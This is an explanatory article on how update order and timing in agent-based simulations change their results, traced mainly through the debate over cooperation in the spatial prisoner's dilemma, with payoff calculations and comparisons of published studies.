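# How update order and timing change the results of agent-based simulations

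## What does it mean for simulated agents to update together or one at a time?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents each follow their own rules while a researcher observes how the whole population behaves. The agents may represent people, firms, animals or cells. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) identify the defining feature as representing every entity and interaction individually, whereas other models use averages or one representative agent. Modelling agents individually makes it easy to give them different properties, and patterns can appear that nobody wrote into the rules. It also makes most of these models impossible to solve with mathematics alone, so researchers run them and observe the results.

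Each agent has a state (its opinion, its strategy, whether it works or has retired) and an update rule for choosing its next state based on its own state and what it sees of others. *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems* (Axtell, 2000) studies a model of retirement in which some agents are imitators. An imitator retires if more than half of the people in its social network who are eligible to retire have already done so. This rule doesn't specify whether all the imitators count their retired friends at the same moment or go one after another, in which case the tenth imitator's count includes any friends among the first nine who have just retired.

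A simulation's schedule determines which agents update, when, and on what information. Axtell calls this the "activation regime". Fatès (2014) calls it the "updating scheme" in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*, a survey of research on grids of simple interacting cells. Fatès warns that researchers have no agreed definition of asynchronism and often use several names for one scheme.

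Axtell compared two update schedules in models of trade, cultural transmission and firm formation, and reports that the aggregate results were indistinguishable in many circumstances but differed significantly in certain cases. In an influential example of such a difference, Huberman and Glance found in 1993 that cooperation in a simulated game vanished once the players stopped updating at the same time.

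### The main schedules

Under synchronous updating, all agents compute their next state from the same snapshot and change together. The program computes and stores every agent's next state before applying any of them, so the order in which it goes through the agents has no effect. Mesa's *Agent Activation*, a tutorial for a current Python library for agent-based models, does this in two lines of code, one for "compute" and one for "advance". Fatès points out that this is a strong assumption, because every cell must read its neighbors, process what it has read and change within a single step.

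An update schedule is asynchronous if the agents do not all change together. In the simplest kind, fixed-order sequential updating, agents change one at a time in the same order every round, and each sees the changes made before its turn. A programmer may take the order from the layout (left to right, top to bottom) or draw it at random once and keep it. According to the Mesa tutorial, a fixed order can introduce a systematic bias because the agents at the front of the list may have a permanent advantage.

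Reshuffling the list before every round removes the permanent advantage. Each agent still acts exactly once per round, but its position changes. An agent that comes last in one round and first in the next acts twice in a row. One that comes first and then last waits while every other agent acts twice. Reshuffled random order is what a beginner is most likely to get by default. In NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models, the basic command for making agents act is "ask". The *ask* entry in the NetLogo dictionary specifies that agents take their turns in random order. *The fundamentals of NetLogo*, a textbook chapter, explains that each agent finishes all its commands before the next one starts. Mesa recommends the same schedule as the default.

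When agents are picked at random with replacement, there are no rounds. At each step the program updates one agent drawn at random from the whole population, and the next draw may pick the same agent again. Fatès calls this "fully asynchronous updating" and notes that many researchers consider it the most natural choice. They reason that real time is continuous and two events almost never happen at exactly the same instant, so only the order of events matters. He accepts this argument where a change of state takes practically no time, as in radioactive decay, but doubts that it holds in general.

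In *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Grilo and Correia (2007) argue that updating agents one at a time is as artificial as updating them all at once. They say that interactions between people or animals take time, and that an ongoing interaction cannot use the outcome of another that has not finished. They also see no reason to suppose that exactly one agent is active at any moment. They used partial synchrony instead, in which every agent has the same probability α (the synchrony rate) of updating at each step, and the selected agents update simultaneously from a common snapshot. At α = 1 updating is fully synchronous, and when α is close to 1/N, where N is the number of agents, about one agent updates per step.

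Partial synchrony with a small α usually approximates random picks closely, and *Our first agent-based evolutionary model*, another textbook chapter, treats the difference as small when the probability of revision is low. This approximation is not always safe. Fatès gives the example of a grid on which each cell takes the state that is in the minority around it. A mixed grid can never become uniform if cells change strictly one at a time, but it can if two neighbors have even a tiny chance of changing at once.

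The last main schedule is event-driven. Each agent has its own clock, which rings at random intervals and triggers the agent's update. The program keeps a list of coming events in order of time, jumps to the earliest, carries it out and draws a new time for that agent's next update. If the clocks are independent and equally fast, and a clock's chance of ringing in the next second doesn't depend on how long ago it last rang, then every agent is equally likely to be next. The sequence of updates is then statistically the same as with random picks, so Fatès treats the two schedules as nearly equivalent after a change of time scale. Event-driven scheduling is more flexible, though, because the clocks can also run at different speeds. Mesa's *Event Scheduling & Time* tutorial covers one-off events, recurring events and priorities between events, and shows how to combine them with ordinary rounds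 in one model.

### Matching runs by the number of updates

A "step" means different things under different schedules. In a population of 6,400 agents, a synchronous step updates all 6,400, while a step that picks one agent at random updates only that agent. After 200 steps, the synchronous run would have made 1,280,000 updates and the random run 200, so any difference in their results might only reflect how few updates the random run had made.

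Researchers therefore compare runs by generation, meaning as many single updates as there are agents. Grilo and Correia used a grid of 80 × 80 = 6,400 players. They ran the synchronous simulations for 200 steps before measuring anything, then averaged the share of cooperators over the next 100. With α below 1, they waited for 1,280,000 individual updates and measured over the next 640,000, which also makes 200 generations followed by 100. *Mean Dynamics*, a textbook chapter on approximating such models with equations, similarly defines one unit of time as the number of steps in which each agent gets one chance to change on average, which is 1 divided by the probability of revision.

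Matching the total does not match how the updates fall on individuals. With random picks, the chance that one draw misses a given agent is 1 − 1/N, and the chance that all N draws of a generation miss it is

(1 − 1/N)^N.

The chance that an agent does not act in a generation is 0.349 for 10 agents and 0.366 for 100, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as N grows. In a typical generation, about 37% of the agents do not act, another 37% act once, 18% act twice, and the remaining 8% act three times or more. Partial synchrony lies in between. At α = 0.5, a generation takes two steps on average, and each agent has a 25% chance of missing both.

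Axtell's two schedules differ only in how often agents are active. In one, every agent is active exactly once per period, and in the other, each agent is active a random number of times, with an average of one. When a pattern disappears after a switch from synchronous updating to random picks, the cause could be that agents no longer move together, that they no longer move equally often, or both. Reshuffled random order separates these causes because agents move one at a time but still equally often.

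### Two agents that want to match

A example with two agents shows how the update schedule can affect a simulation's results. Agents A and B are each either red or blue, and each tries to match the other by switching to the color the other shows when it updates. A starts on red and B on blue.

Under synchronous updating, both agents read the same snapshot, "A red, B blue". A switches to blue and B switches to red. They still disagree, so they swap back at the next step and keep swapping forever. If they act one at a time and A goes first, A sees that B is blue and switches to blue. B then sees that A is blue and stays blue. They agree after one switch, and the agreement lasts because it is a fixed point, a state of the whole system in which no agent would change under its update rule.

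Both versions have the same fixed points, all red and all blue, but the schedule affects whether the agents ever reach one. Under partial synchrony, each agent updates with probability α at each step. If the two agents disagree, they come to agree as soon as exactly one of them updates. This has probability 2α(1 − α) at each step, so the average wait is 1/(2α(1 − α)) steps. Each step counts as α of a generation, so the average wait in generations is 1/(2(1 − α)), which is one generation at α = 0.5, five at α = 0.9 and fifty at α = 0.99. The agents swap colors endlessly only when α is exactly 1, although a short run at α = 0.99 could easily look the same.

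### Order, rate and delay

Timing has three parts, and the two agents are enough to tell them apart.

Order means which agent acts first. If A always goes first, the pair always settles on blue, which was B's color. If a coin toss decides who goes first, they settle on blue half the time and red the other half. In this example, the agents always end up agreeing, and the order determines which color they agree on.

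An agent's rate is how often it acts. If agents A and B act on independent random clocks and A's rings ten times as often as B's, A has a 10/11 chance (about 91%) of moving first. The first to move adopts the other's color, so the faster agent usually conforms to the slower one.

Delay is the age of the information an agent acts on. If A moves first and B second, but B acts on the color A showed at the start of the round, then A turns blue, B still sees red and turns red, and the endless swapping returns even though the agents never move at the same moment. Synchronous updating amounts to taking turns with information that is up to one round old. Delay can also arise when messages between agents travel slowly or get lost. Fatès describes work by Bouré and colleagues in which cells sometimes fail to receive a neighbor's new state. Some of the abrupt changes in behavior that appear when cells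 skip updates did not appear when messages failed instead, so the two disturbances are not interchangeable.

### When a modeling choice produces the result

Galán and colleagues distinguish a model's core assumptions, which the modeler believes matter for its purpose, from its accessory assumptions, which are there only because the program won't run without them. They call a significant result an artifact if it comes from an accessory assumption that the modeler wrongly thought was irrelevant. In their example, a model's main result disappears when the cells of its grid are hexagons instead of squares, although the modeler had thought the shape made no difference.

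An error is a mismatch between what the programmer thinks the model is and what it actually is. For example, a programmer might intend synchronous updating but write each new state straight into the live grid, so that later agents see it. An artifact can arise even when the code works as intended. If the code correctly updates all agents at the same time and this produces a pattern that depends on simultaneous updating, the pattern is an artifact if the modeler attributes it to the agents' preferences. Checking the code against its specification won't reveal this mistake. Researchers disagree about whether every result that depends on the schedule is an artifact.

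Readers of a published model often cannot check how its agents update. *VISA* (He, 2026), a proposed standard for describing agent-based models, includes the schedule among its eight required tables. It cites a replication study by Zhang and Robinson, which found that the original descriptions often left out the order of activation.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a test case

Much of the evidence on update schedules comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoffs, using their standard letters.

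| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

The game requires T > R > P > S. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators would.

Simulations commonly use a version with a single parameter, b, where R = 1, T = b > 1, and P = S = 0. The temptation payoff b is what a defector earns against a cooperator. In the spatial form of the game, each player occupies a grid cell and plays against its eight neighbors, so a cooperator with n cooperating neighbors earns n and a defector with n cooperating neighbors earns nb. At b = 1.5, a defector beside six cooperators earns 9, more than the 8 that a cooperator earns when all its neighbors cooperate. Because P = S, a player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so the game is not strictly a prisoner's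 dilemma. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, restore the strict ranking in one of their tests by setting P = 0.1.

Players change strategy by an imitation rule, copying a neighbor's strategy according to its payoff. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm program one such rule, "imitate the best neighbor", under two schedules. In the synchronous version, all players play, then all choose which strategy to copy, and then all switch. In the version with reshuffled random order, each player in turn plays, chooses a strategy and switches immediately. This version needs an extra instruction that makes a player's neighbors play again before the player compares payoffs, because some of the players around those neighbors may have switched since the payoffs were last computed. Without the replay, players would compare outdated payoffs, so the program would introduce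 a delay as well as a new update order.

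## Does cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma survive one-at-a-time updating?

Cooperation survives one-at-a-time updating for some payoffs and disappears for others, though it took several years of argument to establish this. The argument began with a model that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in *Nature* in 1992. An earlier grid model, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, had let neighbors play each other repeatedly, so a player could punish a defector in later rounds. Nowak and May removed the repetition. Their players had no memory, and each was either a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators die out under these conditions when everyone in the population is equally likely to meet everyone else, but they persisted on the grid.

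Nowak and Sigmund (1999) describe the procedure in *Games on Grids*. In each generation, every player plays one round against each of its eight neighbors and, in the version that became famous, one round against itself. Each cell then goes to the strategy of the player with the highest total payoff among the cell's owner and its eight neighbors, and all the cells change at once. The payoffs are the simplified ones, with b as the only parameter. Chance plays no part after the starting grid is set.

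For b between 1.8 and 2.0, the grid never settled. Small clusters of cooperators grew, collided and broke up, but the share of cooperators converged to about 0.318 from many different starting grids. When the model started with a single defector in a symmetrical grid of cooperators, it produced kaleidoscopic patterns that Nowak and Sigmund compare to Persian carpets.

### Why the range runs from 1.8 to 2.0

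The payoffs along a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors explain this range, and most of the later dispute depends on them. A cooperator on the boundary has five cooperating neighbors and also plays itself, so it earns 6. A defector on the boundary has three cooperating neighbors, so it earns 3b. If b is below 2, the cooperator earns more and the boundary moves into the defectors' region.

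A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbors and earns 5b. A cooperator can earn at most 9, when all its neighbors cooperate. If b is above 1.8, 5b is more than 9, so every cooperator next to the corner copies the defector. When b is between 1.8 and 2.0, cooperators advance along straight edges while defectors advance from corners, and neither side can eliminate the other.

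The exact value of b within this range makes no difference. A cooperator's score is a whole number up to 9, and a defector's is b times a whole number up to 8. No value of b strictly between 1.8 and 2.0 makes a cooperator's score equal a defector's, so the ranking of scores never changes and every b in the range produces the same run. This makes the constant 0.318 look less universal. It is notable that so many starting grids led to it, but changing b within the range only repeated the same run.

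### Huberman and Glance's rerun

Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected that real societies seldom have a global clock that makes everyone act at once, and they reran the model without one. Their paper, *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), used a 99 × 99 grid of players with fixed boundaries. The grid began with all players cooperating except one defector in the center.

They first ran the synchronous version and got Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, shown at generation 217. For the second version, they divided time into steps so short that at most one player updated in each. That player took the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighborhood, and its neighbors' scores already reflected every earlier change. They matched the two versions by generation so that both had equal time to develop.

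Huberman and Glance report that whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector, all the players were defecting within about a hundred generations.

The loss of the symmetrical pattern was to be expected. A symmetrical grid stays symmetrical if all the cells follow the same rule at the same moment, but updating cells one by one in random order breaks the symmetry almost immediately. The loss of the cooperators is harder to explain, because the payoffs, the copying rule and the starting grid were all the same as before.

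Huberman and Glance do not state their value of b. Their experiment can still be repeated, because their synchronous run reproduces a pattern from the 1.8 to 2.0 range, and any value in that range gives the same results. The omission matters more for their conclusions, because they tested what amounts to a single game and wrote that their results cast doubt on others' conclusions about territoriality and cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund later summarized Huberman and Glance's position as saying that spatial games offer little hope of explaining cooperation in biological communities, which is a stronger claim than any in Huberman and Glance's paper.

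### The test with delayed scores

Huberman and Glance also considered whether synchronous updating, in which everyone acts on the last round's scores, might be a fair model of a world where information takes time to travel. To test this, they kept the one-at-a-time schedule but had players compare old scores instead of current ones.

Cooperation came back, and it settled at a higher level when the delay was longer. With delays of several generations, the grid also took longer to settle.

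This result complicates their main finding. Synchronous updating combines simultaneous moves with old information, and the first rerun removed both. The delay test restored only the old information, and some cooperation returned, so the age of the information must account for at least part of the difference between the two schedules. Huberman and Glance describe the test in two sentences and give no numbers for the delays or the resulting cooperation, so it is impossible to judge how large that part is. They concluded from the test only that a model with delays can have complicated dynamics of its own and does not reduce to the synchronous case.

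### The reply of 1994

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, replied that the essential results also hold in continuous time. They varied b across the whole range from 1 to 2, and they loosened the rule for copying as well as the schedule. Under the original rule the best scorer always takes the cell. In the new rule a high score only makes success more likely. The probability that a cell holds a cooperator in the next generation is

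Σ Aᵢᵐ sᵢ / Σ Aᵢᵐ,

where the sums run over the players in the cell's neighborhood, Aᵢ is the score of player i, and sᵢ is 1 if that player cooperates and 0 if it defects. The number m controls how much scores count. At m = 0 they don't count at all, and every player in the neighborhood has an equal chance of taking the cell. At m = 1 the chances are proportional to the scores. As m grows toward infinity, the rule becomes Nowak and May's original one.

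On a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors at b = 1.85, a defector's neighborhood contains three cooperators with 6 points each, three defectors with 5.55 each (including itself) and three defectors farther back with 0. Under the original rule, this defector always becomes a cooperator, but at m = 1 the probability is 18/(18 + 16.65), or about 52%. A cooperator on the boundary always stays a cooperator under the original rule, but at m = 1 it has a 27% chance of becoming a defector.

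According to Nowak and Sigmund's summary, the group ran this model under both schedules and, in its reply, confirmed Huberman and Glance's result for the game they had studied. With the original rule and large values of b, cooperators and defectors coexisted only under synchronous updating. But cooperators persisted under both schedules in substantial regions of payoffs and rules. At m = 1, cooperation even survived for more values of b under one-at-a-time updating than under synchronous updating, although the region where it survived was rather small under either schedule.

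The group also tried random neighborhoods and random dispersal, which made no essential difference. When they allowed cells to stay empty if the players around them had scored poorly, cooperation survived easily, even at m = 1 and with very large b, because defectors ruined their own surroundings and cooperators moved into the vacant cells.

The reply by Nowak and colleagues is better evidence that cooperation can persist than of how much the update schedule raises or lowers it. Grilo and Correia's *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?* points out that the reply presents its results as snapshots of the grid, which makes the size of the effect hard to measure. Two grids can both contain surviving cooperators even if one has far fewer of them.

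### The exchange of 1996

Huberman and Glance had compared full synchrony with none, which left open whether cooperation would survive in a partly synchronized population. Arijit Mukherji, Vijay Rajan and James Slagle tested this in *Nature* in 1996. According to *Robustness and fragility*, cooperation in the original setting disappeared when only about 15% of the players failed to synchronize. Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle also showed that the result was sensitive to noise, meaning occasional random choices of strategy.

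This is a stronger criticism than Huberman and Glance's. With a threshold near 15%, the synchronous model fails even as an approximation to a population in which about 85% of the players still update together. It might have been a usable approximation if cooperation had declined gradually as fewer players updated at the same time.

In *Robustness of cooperation*, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1996) replied in the same journal. *Robustness and fragility* cites this reply and the group's 1994 papers for the point that cooperation is much more robust at lower values of b. Both findings can be true, because Mukherji and his co-authors' 15% figure applies to the original setting, where b is high.

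### Changing one assumption at a time

The two sides had often changed different things, so their results are hard to compare. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm's textbook chapter *Robustness and fragility* puts the main changes into one program that readers can run. Its baseline is Nowak and May's model at b = 1.85 on an 81 × 81 grid, with 90% of the starting population cooperating. In the long run, about 32% of the players cooperate. The chapter then makes four changes to this baseline, one at a time.

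The table lists their results alongside the scores at a straight boundary, which follow from the payoffs. The last row combines all four changes at a lower b.

| Setting | Cooperator at the boundary | Defector at the boundary | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.85, original model | 6 | 5.55 | about 32% |
| Sequential updating | 6 | 5.55 | none |
| Noise of 0.04 | 6 | 5.55 | about 15% |
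| Noise of 0.05 | 6 | 5.55 | about 3% |
| No self-play | 5 | 5.55 | none emerges |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 | 6 | 6.15 | none emerges |
| b = 1.3, all four changes, noise of 0.05 | 5 | 4.4 | above 50% |

Self-play gives each cooperator an extra point and each defector nothing. Without that point, cooperators at the boundary of a cluster score too little for it to expand. Whether self-play makes sense depends on what a cell represents. *Robustness and fragility* quotes the biologists Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli, who thought it natural to leave self-play out if a cell holds one individual, and perhaps more natural to include it if the cell holds a population with the same strategy.

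A payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection has a similar effect. A defector at the boundary plays five other defectors and itself, which adds 0.6 to its score and puts it ahead. At b = 1.85 the boundary stops advancing once the payoff for mutual defection exceeds 0.075. This also helps reconcile the rerun with Nowak and May's finding, reported in the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, that a true prisoner's dilemma behaved much like their simplified game if the departure from zero was very small. In their version, a cooperator lost slightly when it played a defector, and at b = 1.85 the boundary still advances with a loss of up to 0.15 per encounter. At this b, the simplified game is therefore a fair stand-in only for games extremely close to it.

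If the starting grid has very many cooperators, some small clusters can survive either change because they are frozen in place, but a little noise destroys them.

Here, noise is the small probability that a player due to update picks a strategy at random. As noise increases, cooperation falls unevenly, from about 32% to 15% at a noise level of 0.04 and then to 3% at 0.05, where random choices alone would produce 2.5%. The 15% also depends on where the run begins, because with low noise the model has two regimes, one with coexistence and one with almost universal defection. Runs with few initial cooperators tend to end up in the defection regime, and a run may take extremely long to switch regimes.

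Sequential updating removes cooperation completely, as Huberman and Glance had found. They picked players at random, whereas Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, in their textbook, reshuffled the order every round so that all players updated equally often. Cooperation still vanished, so unequal numbers of updates cannot be the whole explanation. Like noise, sequential updating leaves the boundary scores unchanged, with cooperators still ahead by 6 to 5.55, so the cause must lie in how irregular changes break up the boundary.

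At b = 1.3, by contrast, more than half of the players cooperated in the long run when Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm made all four changes together, with noise at 0.05 and only 25% cooperators at the start. At a straight boundary, a cooperator scores 5 and a defector 4.4. That lead is larger than in the original model, even though cooperators have lost the point from self-play and defectors now earn something from each other.

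### What was refuted

Huberman and Glance refuted the idea that the 0.318 result applies generally to cooperation among neighbors. The result requires players who move almost perfectly in unison, nearly always copy the best scorer, play against themselves and earn next to nothing from mutual defection. Nowak and Sigmund write that the model's main results do not depend on whether players also play themselves. This may be right for the finding that cooperators can persist on a grid, but the textbook reruns show that it is wrong at b = 1.85, the setting that yields 0.318.

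The broad finding survived. Huberman and Glance's statement that a single defector always leads to universal defection does not extend to every b between 1 and 2. A lone defector in the middle of the grid earns 8b, which is less than 9 if b is below 1.125. Each of its neighbors can also see a cooperator who earns 9, so none of them copies the defector, whatever order they update in. The defector earns more than any of its neighbors, so it doesn't change either, and the grid stays at a fixed point with one defector in it.

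Later work indicates that the 1993 result applies to a limited range of games. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) compared both update schedules across a wide range of payoffs. When players copied their best neighbor, the outcomes were mostly similar. The clearest differences appeared for b above about 1.67, in a region that includes Huberman and Glance's game. Players in the 2008 study did not play against themselves, so it does not exactly repeat the 1993 experiment.

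Neither side's evidence shows that one-at-a-time updating generally helps or harms cooperation. Nowak and colleagues found conditions under which it helped cooperators. In the run at b = 1.3, cooperation survived it comfortably, but only with players who nearly always copied their best-scoring neighbor. *Robustness and fragility* warns that this copying rule is itself a strong source of cooperation in the model.

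## Why does the schedule change how much cooperation there is, and in which games?

Cooperators die out under sequential updating at b = 1.85 even though they outscore defectors on a straight boundary by 6 to 5.55. These scores apply only while the boundary is straight. Synchronous updating moves a straight boundary but keeps it straight. Under sequential updating, the first player to change puts a bump in the boundary, which changes the scores of nearby players.

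### One convert on a straight front

The grid below shows a straight front, with cooperators (C) above and defectors (D) below. The numbers are scores at b = 1.85 under Nowak and May's rules, including self-play, and the pattern continues in every direction.

```
C 9      C 9      C 9      C 9      C 9
C 6      C 6      C 6      C 6      C 6
D 5.55   D 5.55   D 5.55   D 5.55   D 5.55
D 0      D 0      D 0      D 0      D 0
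```

The best scorer a defector on the front can see is a cooperator with 6, so the defector will switch to cooperation. A cooperator on the front can see players in the row behind it who earn 9, so it will keep cooperating.

Under synchronous updating, the whole row of defectors switches at once. The front moves down one row and stays straight, so the same scores recur and the front moves again at the next step.

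Under sequential updating, one defector switches first. Here it is the one in the middle:

```
C 9      C 9      C 9      C 9      C 9
C 6      C 7      C 7      C 7      C 6
D 5.55   D 7.40   C 4      D 7.40   D 5.55
D 0      D 1.85   D 1.85   D 1.85   D 0
```

The convert raises the scores of all its neighbors, but it helps defectors more than cooperators. The three cooperators above it each gain 1 point and now earn 7. The defectors on either side each gain 1.85 and now earn 7.40 from four cooperating neighbors. The highest scorer in the convert's neighborhood is now a defector, so the convert goes back to defecting on its next turn.

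No other player joins it in the meantime, because the defectors beside it already earn more than any cooperator they can see, and the next defectors along the row can see those 7.40 scores too. Defectors farther away can still switch, but the same thing happens to them. Players along the front therefore keep changing strategy while the front stays in place.

A front that moves in unison advances at any b below 2. A lone convert keeps its new strategy only if 4b is less than 7, which means b must be below 1.75. Even then, the advance can leave gaps. A defector caught between two converts has five cooperating neighbors and earns 5b. Each of those cooperators has this defector as a neighbor, so it earns at most 8. If b is above 1.6, the defector earns more than any of them and the gap cannot close.

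Cooperators also lose ground at corners, which matters because a stalled front alone would not eliminate them. A defector at a corner earns 5b = 9.25, more than any cooperator, under either schedule. With synchronous updating, cooperators can make up these losses along the straight edges, but with sequential updating they cannot. Between b = 1.75 and b = 1.8, a lone convert still fails, but the defector at the corner earns less than 9, so defection cannot spread from there. The range of b in which the schedule determines whether cooperators survive should therefore be 1.8 to 2.0. This argument covers only straight edges and square corners, so the evidence that cooperators die out comes from simulations.

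The same argument suggests why cooperation returned when Huberman and Glance had players compare old scores. After the first defector switches to cooperation, the other defectors along the front still see a cooperator's score of 6 and a defector's score of 5.55, so more of them can switch before the defector's score of 7.40 becomes visible.

### When almost everyone moves together

In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, Saif and Gade (2009) varied the synchrony rate α across the whole range between asynchronous and synchronous updating, keeping Nowak and May's neighborhoods and self-play. They found that cooperators' survival depended on α only when b was between 1.8 and 2.0, as the scores at edges and corners suggest.

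Within that range, the long-run share of cooperators dropped abruptly from a substantial level to zero as α fell. Physicists call this a first-order transition, the kind water undergoes when it freezes. At b = 1.83, on a 60 × 60 grid that began with 70% cooperators, coexistence lasted at α = 0.905 but eventually collapsed at α = 0.8925. This threshold is close to the one Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle found, where cooperation disappeared when about 15% of players failed to synchronize.

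A few players missing their turn can reverse the advance of a whole row of cooperators. At α = 0.9, the chance that a defector on the front misses its turn while the defectors on both sides of it switch is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. If the rest of the row has switched, the remaining defector touches five cooperators and earns more than 9. All five will copy it when they next update, including the three who were cooperating before the front moved. This calculation does not predict a threshold of exactly 0.9.

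Just below the threshold, cooperators and defectors coexist for a very long time before the collapse. Saif and Gade found that this time grows exponentially as α approaches the threshold. A researcher who stopped a run too early would wrongly record stable cooperation. On a 100 × 100 grid, Saif and Gade discarded the first million steps before measuring.

### How players copy each other

All of this depends on players always copying the best scorer. Grilo and Correia relaxed that assumption in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2008), using the proportional copying formula from Nowak and colleagues' 1994 reply. As the exponent m in that formula grows, the rule approaches always copying the best scorer.

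Grilo and Correia placed 2,500 players on 50 × 50 grids, on partly or wholly rewired versions of those grids, and on scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbors. No player played against itself. On each of eight networks, they tried eight values of m, ten values of α from 0.1 to 1, and eleven values of b from 1 to 2, and they ran each of the 7,040 combinations 30 times.

In the large majority of cases, cooperation increased as α fell. Asynchronous updating reduced cooperation only when m was large enough that players almost always copied their best neighbor. The smaller m was, the more cooperators gained from a lower α. In some settings, cooperators appeared only once α fell below a threshold, often very close to 1. This is the reverse of Saif and Gade's result, where cooperators survived only near full synchrony.

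Newth and Cornforth reported in 2007 that synchronous updating supported more cooperators than any of the asynchronous schedules they tried. Grilo and Correia attribute the disagreement to the copying rule, because Newth and Cornforth, like Huberman and Glance, tested only copying the best. Their explanation is convincing because their own runs show the same loss of cooperation under asynchronous updating with that rule.

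Their claim that asynchronous updating helps "in general" is weaker, because it partly reflects which settings they chose. Six of their eight values of m were 10 or lower, and more values above 10 would have produced more cases in which asynchronous updating hurts. They justify this choice by arguing that people and animals misjudge, mishear and make mistakes, so perfect copying of the best neighbor is unrealistic.

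They also checked whether the randomness of the timing matters. In one set of runs, every player updated at fixed intervals, every second, fifth or tenth step, but different players started at different points in the cycle. The results were almost the same as with random updates at the matching values of α. Since players in the periodic runs update equally often and at regular intervals, the effect doesn't require irregular timing or unequal numbers of turns. It must come mainly from players not all updating at once.

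### Why some copying rules are insensitive

In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia compared this rule with the replicator rule. Under the replicator rule, a player picks one neighbor at random and copies it only if that neighbor earned more on average per game. The probability of copying is then the difference in average earnings divided by b.

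To measure sensitivity, they took the standard deviation of the share of cooperators across the ten values of α for each b, then added up these standard deviations for all eleven values of b. On a grid with 10% of its links rewired, the total was 0.314 for copying the best and 0.014 for the replicator rule. The average standard deviation per value of b was therefore about 3 percentage points for copying the best and about a tenth of a point for the replicator rule. The average for copying the best is modest because the schedule makes little difference at many values of b.

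One likely reason for the low figure is that players change slowly under the replicator rule. At b = 1.5 without self-play, a defector on a straight front earns an average of 0.5625 per game, and a cooperator there earns 0.625. The defector has a 3/8 chance of picking one of those cooperators and then a 4.2% chance of copying it, so it has about a 1.6% chance of switching per step. Hardly any neighboring players therefore change at the same moment, even under synchronous updating. This makes the synchronous run similar to a sequential one, so changing the schedule has little effect.

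Slow rules also need long runs. Roca and colleagues criticized an earlier survey of spatial games by Christoph Hauert because its runs with probabilistic rules were more than ten times too short to settle. A comparison of schedules could be misleading for the same reason if cooperation under one of them had not yet reached its final level.

Grilo and Correia modified the two rules one feature at a time to find out which features cause sensitivity. When they let players under the replicator rule copy worse-paid neighbors, the outcome began to depend on α. Sensitivity also rose when they made players under the replicator rule more likely to pick their best neighbor and to copy it. When they stopped players under the proportional rule from switching to the strategy with the lower combined score, most of the sensitivity disappeared for m below 10.

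Sensitivity thus has two separate sources, which respond to noise in opposite ways. Players copy worse-paid neighbors more often as m falls and copy the best neighbor more reliably as m rises. The model was least sensitive in between, at m of about 10. Grilo and Correia also found that sensitivity roughly doubled, from 0.014 to 0.030, when players under the replicator rule took all their neighbors into account. They treat this as inconclusive because cooperators and defectors then coexisted at more values of b, which by itself raises the measure.

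They said they did not know why noise has this effect. Grilo and Correia (2011), in *Effects of asynchronism on evolutionary games*, extended the work to symmetric two-player games in general. Sequential updating again hurt cooperation only when players were very likely to copy their most successful neighbors, and the possibility of irrational choices again played a key role in how sensitive the results were to the update schedule. Cooperation usually changed smoothly as they moved from synchronous to sequential updating, so an abrupt collapse like the one Saif and Gade found is not typical.

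*Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) claims that on grids, copying the best is the only rule whose results depend on synchrony. This conflicts with Grilo and Correia's results for proportional copying, and with the finding in the 1994 reply that at m = 1 cooperation survived for more values of b under one-at-a-time updating. The choice of games may account for some of the conflict. Grilo and Correia's 2008 runs covered only games in which a cooperator earns nothing against a defector, and a survey of many other games could easily miss an effect confined to those. The 2009 paper also reports a large effect of the schedule on scale-free networks, which its authors had not seen described before.

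### Stag Hunt and Snowdrift

That wider survey varies two payoffs. Mutual cooperation still earns 1 and mutual defection 0. A cooperator facing a defector earns S, which need not be zero, and a defector facing a cooperator earns T, which the simpler game calls b. The survey therefore also covers two other well-known games.

| Game | Payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
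|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | S < 0, T > 1 | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift | S > 0, T > 1 | defect | cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | S < 0, T < 1 | cooperate | defect |

The Snowdrift game, also called Hawk-Dove, is named after two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, ran these games with 10,000 players for 10,000 generations and averaged 100 runs for each setting. They concluded that an effect of the schedule is "the exception rather than the rule". With the replicator rule, the two schedules led to virtually identical final levels of cooperation by very similar paths. When players copied the best, the schedule again made little difference in Stag Hunt games. The clear differences were mostly in Snowdrift games with T above 5/3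 and S below about 0.3.

Counting neighbors explains much of this pattern. Their players had eight neighbors and did not play themselves. On a straight front, a defector earns 3T and a cooperator earns 5 + 3S, so a front that moves in unison advances if

3T < 5 + 3S.

After one defector has switched alone, the defectors beside it earn 4T and the best cooperator it can see earns 6 + 2S, so the convert keeps its new strategy only if

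4T < 6 + 2S.

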